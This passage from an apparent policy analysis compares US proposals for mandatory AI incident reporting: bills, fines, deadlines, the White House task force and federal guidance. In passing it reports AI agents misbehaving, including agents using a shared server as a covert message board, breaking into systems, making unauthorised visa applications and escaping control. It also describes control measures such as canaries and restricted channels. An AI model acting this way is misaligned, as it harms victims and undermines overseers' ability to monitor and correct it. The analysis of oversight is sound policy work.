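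Both bills would fine developers for each day a report was late. Suppose a developer reported an incident 84 days after learning of it, the longest OpenAI could have waited in the Australian Medicare case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be 81 days late and the developer could owe $81 million. Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, so the developer would be 77 days late and could owe $154 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bills' much larger fines would make developers take reporting seriously, but combined with a trigger as vague as "loss of control", they could also lead developers to over-report, as American banks do.

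The FRONTIER Act is less strict about what a report contains. Its reporting section bans knowingly false statements in the public report that a developer issues with a new model, but not in incident reports. Other federal laws already punish lying to the government, and Cruise was penalized after filing a misleading crash report. Stating the rule for incident reports in the same law that requires them would still help developers.

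Neither bill had become law by early December. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor of his bill, which was with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the same committee and to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran thought a bill devoted to reporting would attract bipartisan support more easily than a broad one, but on these figures the broad bill did better. If the present Congress does not pass the bills before the new one meets in January, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

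### What the White House wants from developers

President Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with him that he described as "morally binding". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities with strong internal controls, form internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the work, according to iDNES.cz (2026). None of these commitments is a promise to report incidents to the government.

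Within two weeks the administration asked for more. After Anthropic disclosed that its agent had submitted visa applications, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But they named no penalty, and no general federal law backed the demand.

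Developers may comply anyway, because after what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably worry about what officials could do to it even without a reporting law. This pressure can produce reports quickly. But it comes with no definition of an incident, no deadline and no protection for what a developer writes, so a cautious lawyer might advise reporting only what is about to become public.

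The task force gave the job of building a reporting system to one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Stan reports that developers would use the system to give early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Including jailbreaks would cover a weakness like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, even before anyone had used it to do harm. The task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was considering making it mandatory.

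Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that developers must notify the government of problems but that officials should not rely on companies' own accounts. According to MeriTalk, he suggested that outside auditors could report to a company's board, while officials kept the power to check and enforce compliance. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began when Trump created the task force, or 12 February if it began when the task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

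NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents on 16 October, the day after that first meeting. Within about a week, the White House had told developers that notification was "not optional", and the three agencies had told them that much of it was voluntary.

The guidance is nevertheless the most useful of the executive branch's requests, because it describes what a developer has to do before it can report anything. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers keep logs, preserve evidence and find root causes. It also recommends that they let agents communicate only through intended channels, and that they use infrastructure once and then discard it. These last two steps would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to turn a shared server into a message board.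 The agencies also suggest planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has got somewhere it shouldn't be, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an agent touched one, staff would have a clear event to report and much less reason to argue about whether it was serious.

Developers should also set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. For example, when Transluce's researchers noticed odd activity on government websites, they had to contact OpenAI. The agencies want each developer to score the severity of its incidents, but they also list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may call an incident "minor" that another would call "serious", and officials will find it hard to decide which reports to read first.

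The accord has moved faster on internal checks than on reporting. White House officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of the accord's commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether their models access computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The published milestones include no date for telling the government about an incident.

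This could still help, since most of the delay in the best-documented cases of 2026 came before developers noticed anything. If the new controls work, a company might find a break-in within hours instead of months. But under the accord, the news would go only as far as the company's board. Whether it went any further would depend on the company's goodwill or on the system Michael is designing.

### What developers and outside groups say

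Developers have asked for rules that go further than the accord they signed. After the government withdrew its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic asked for binding rules for every frontier developer. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. Both companies had just been through embarrassing episodes and had an interest in looking responsible. They also had a more lasting reason to want a law, since a rule for everyone would make their rivals disclose failures too. Their requests can still be sincere, but they are limited evidence that a developer would accept any particular rule, since companies often support regulation in general and then oppose the details.

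Some business leaders outside the AI industry also want a mandate. In November, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The main obstacle to a mandate is Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. His officials say the danger is falling behind other countries. Kupor argued that slowing American developers would not stop adversaries from advancing. That is a serious objection to pausing AI development, but a weaker one to requiring a short notice, which need not slow anything down. It applies more to what officials might do after reading the notice. Clayton seems to accept this distinction, as he wants candid exchanges that keep the government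 informed without "holding people back".

Others think reporting is far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). People with these views could support a reporting law as a first step, or worry that it would give politicians an excuse to do nothing else.

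It is harder to say what the public wants. The polls that journalists and lawyers cited after November's midterm elections covered the pace of AI, or AI and data centres as election issues. A voter's worry about AI doesn't show whether they want developers to report near misses, or whether they want anyone outside government to see the reports.

Specialists have given more detailed advice. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society took part in NIST's workshop in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists their recommendations, which include common formats for reports, better preservation of evidence and consistent terms for classifying incidents. These would help under almost any law, but a workshop summary can't show how many participants favoured a legal duty.

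### What could change in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January. AP lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals for AI legislation but notes that lawmakers have no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. Trump could veto whatever they pass, so a reporting law probably needs either his consent or considerable Republican support. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

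Moran co-chairs the new congressional AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, plans to help write AI bills and to respond rapidly after incidents, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. Congress might learn of incidents faster this way, but members who depend on contacts will hear mostly what those contacts choose to tell them. An official with a legal right to a report wouldn't have to rely on what contacts chose to share.

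Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A stronger bill with only Democratic sponsors might be harder to pass than the July version.

She also sponsors the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers over hacking by their AI agents. If both bills passed, a candid incident report filed under the July bill could become evidence in a CLAIM Act lawsuit. Her office's summary of the July bill mentions no limit on using reports in court, but Congress could add one like CIRCIA's.

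### Where the agreement ends

The proposals differ in ways that the phrase "incident reporting" conceals.

| Proposal | Mandatory? | What developers would report | Deadline | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | Yes | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | Commerce, which would tell congressional leaders of the worst |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Yes | Four kinds of incident, plus summaries of risk from internal use | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, about every three months for summaries | Commerce, or law enforcement for the 24-hour notice |
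| October federal guidance | No | Control incidents and near misses | No binding one | NIST and the NSA |
| Task force's planned system | Undecided | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Undecided | The federal government |

In 2024 a voluntary system, like the hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed, seemed the natural place to start. A bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would still use voluntary reporting for flaws in AI systems. This approach suits outside researchers, whom the government can hardly order to find flaws, but it suits developers less well because they have the strongest reasons to withhold bad news.

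Politicians who agree on a mandate still disagree about whether it should cover capabilities or only events. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that found its model could help make a nerve agent would not have to report this within 72 hours, because nothing had happened. If the model was in internal use, the developer would have to mention the danger in its next summary, perhaps three months later. Otherwise, it would have to do so in the public report that accompanies a release. Moran's bill would require a report within a week. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would also require prompt reports of dangerous hacking capabilities, loss of control over agents and failures of important safeguards. Moran's and Cantwell's approach is better for early warning.

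The argument over state laws may be the hardest to settle. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring developers to report incidents, and Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Developers would have a single rule to follow, and officials would learn more than they do now because the federal definition is much broader than California's. But states could no longer fill gaps in the federal law, and Congress might take years to do so. Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws, so states could go further, but developers might again have to report the same event under several different rules.

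The proposals also differ on who sees the reports. The FRONTIER Act would keep them confidential, with an anonymous annual summary for Congress and the President from January 2028. But any state attorney general could ask for copies, so a description of an unrepaired weakness could reach up to 50 more offices. Moran's bill would send news of the worst incidents to Congress within two days, which would help members supervise the agencies but increase the chance of a leak. The October guidance instead asks developers to tell the public what they can as early as feasible.

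Too much secrecy could also keep warnings from people who need them. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because OpenAI had publicly announced the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section doesn't require Commerce to warn other developers or likely victims, and it restricts reports to staff with a specific need to know. An official who received OpenAI's report under those rules might reasonably have thought she wasn't allowed to tell Anthropic about it.
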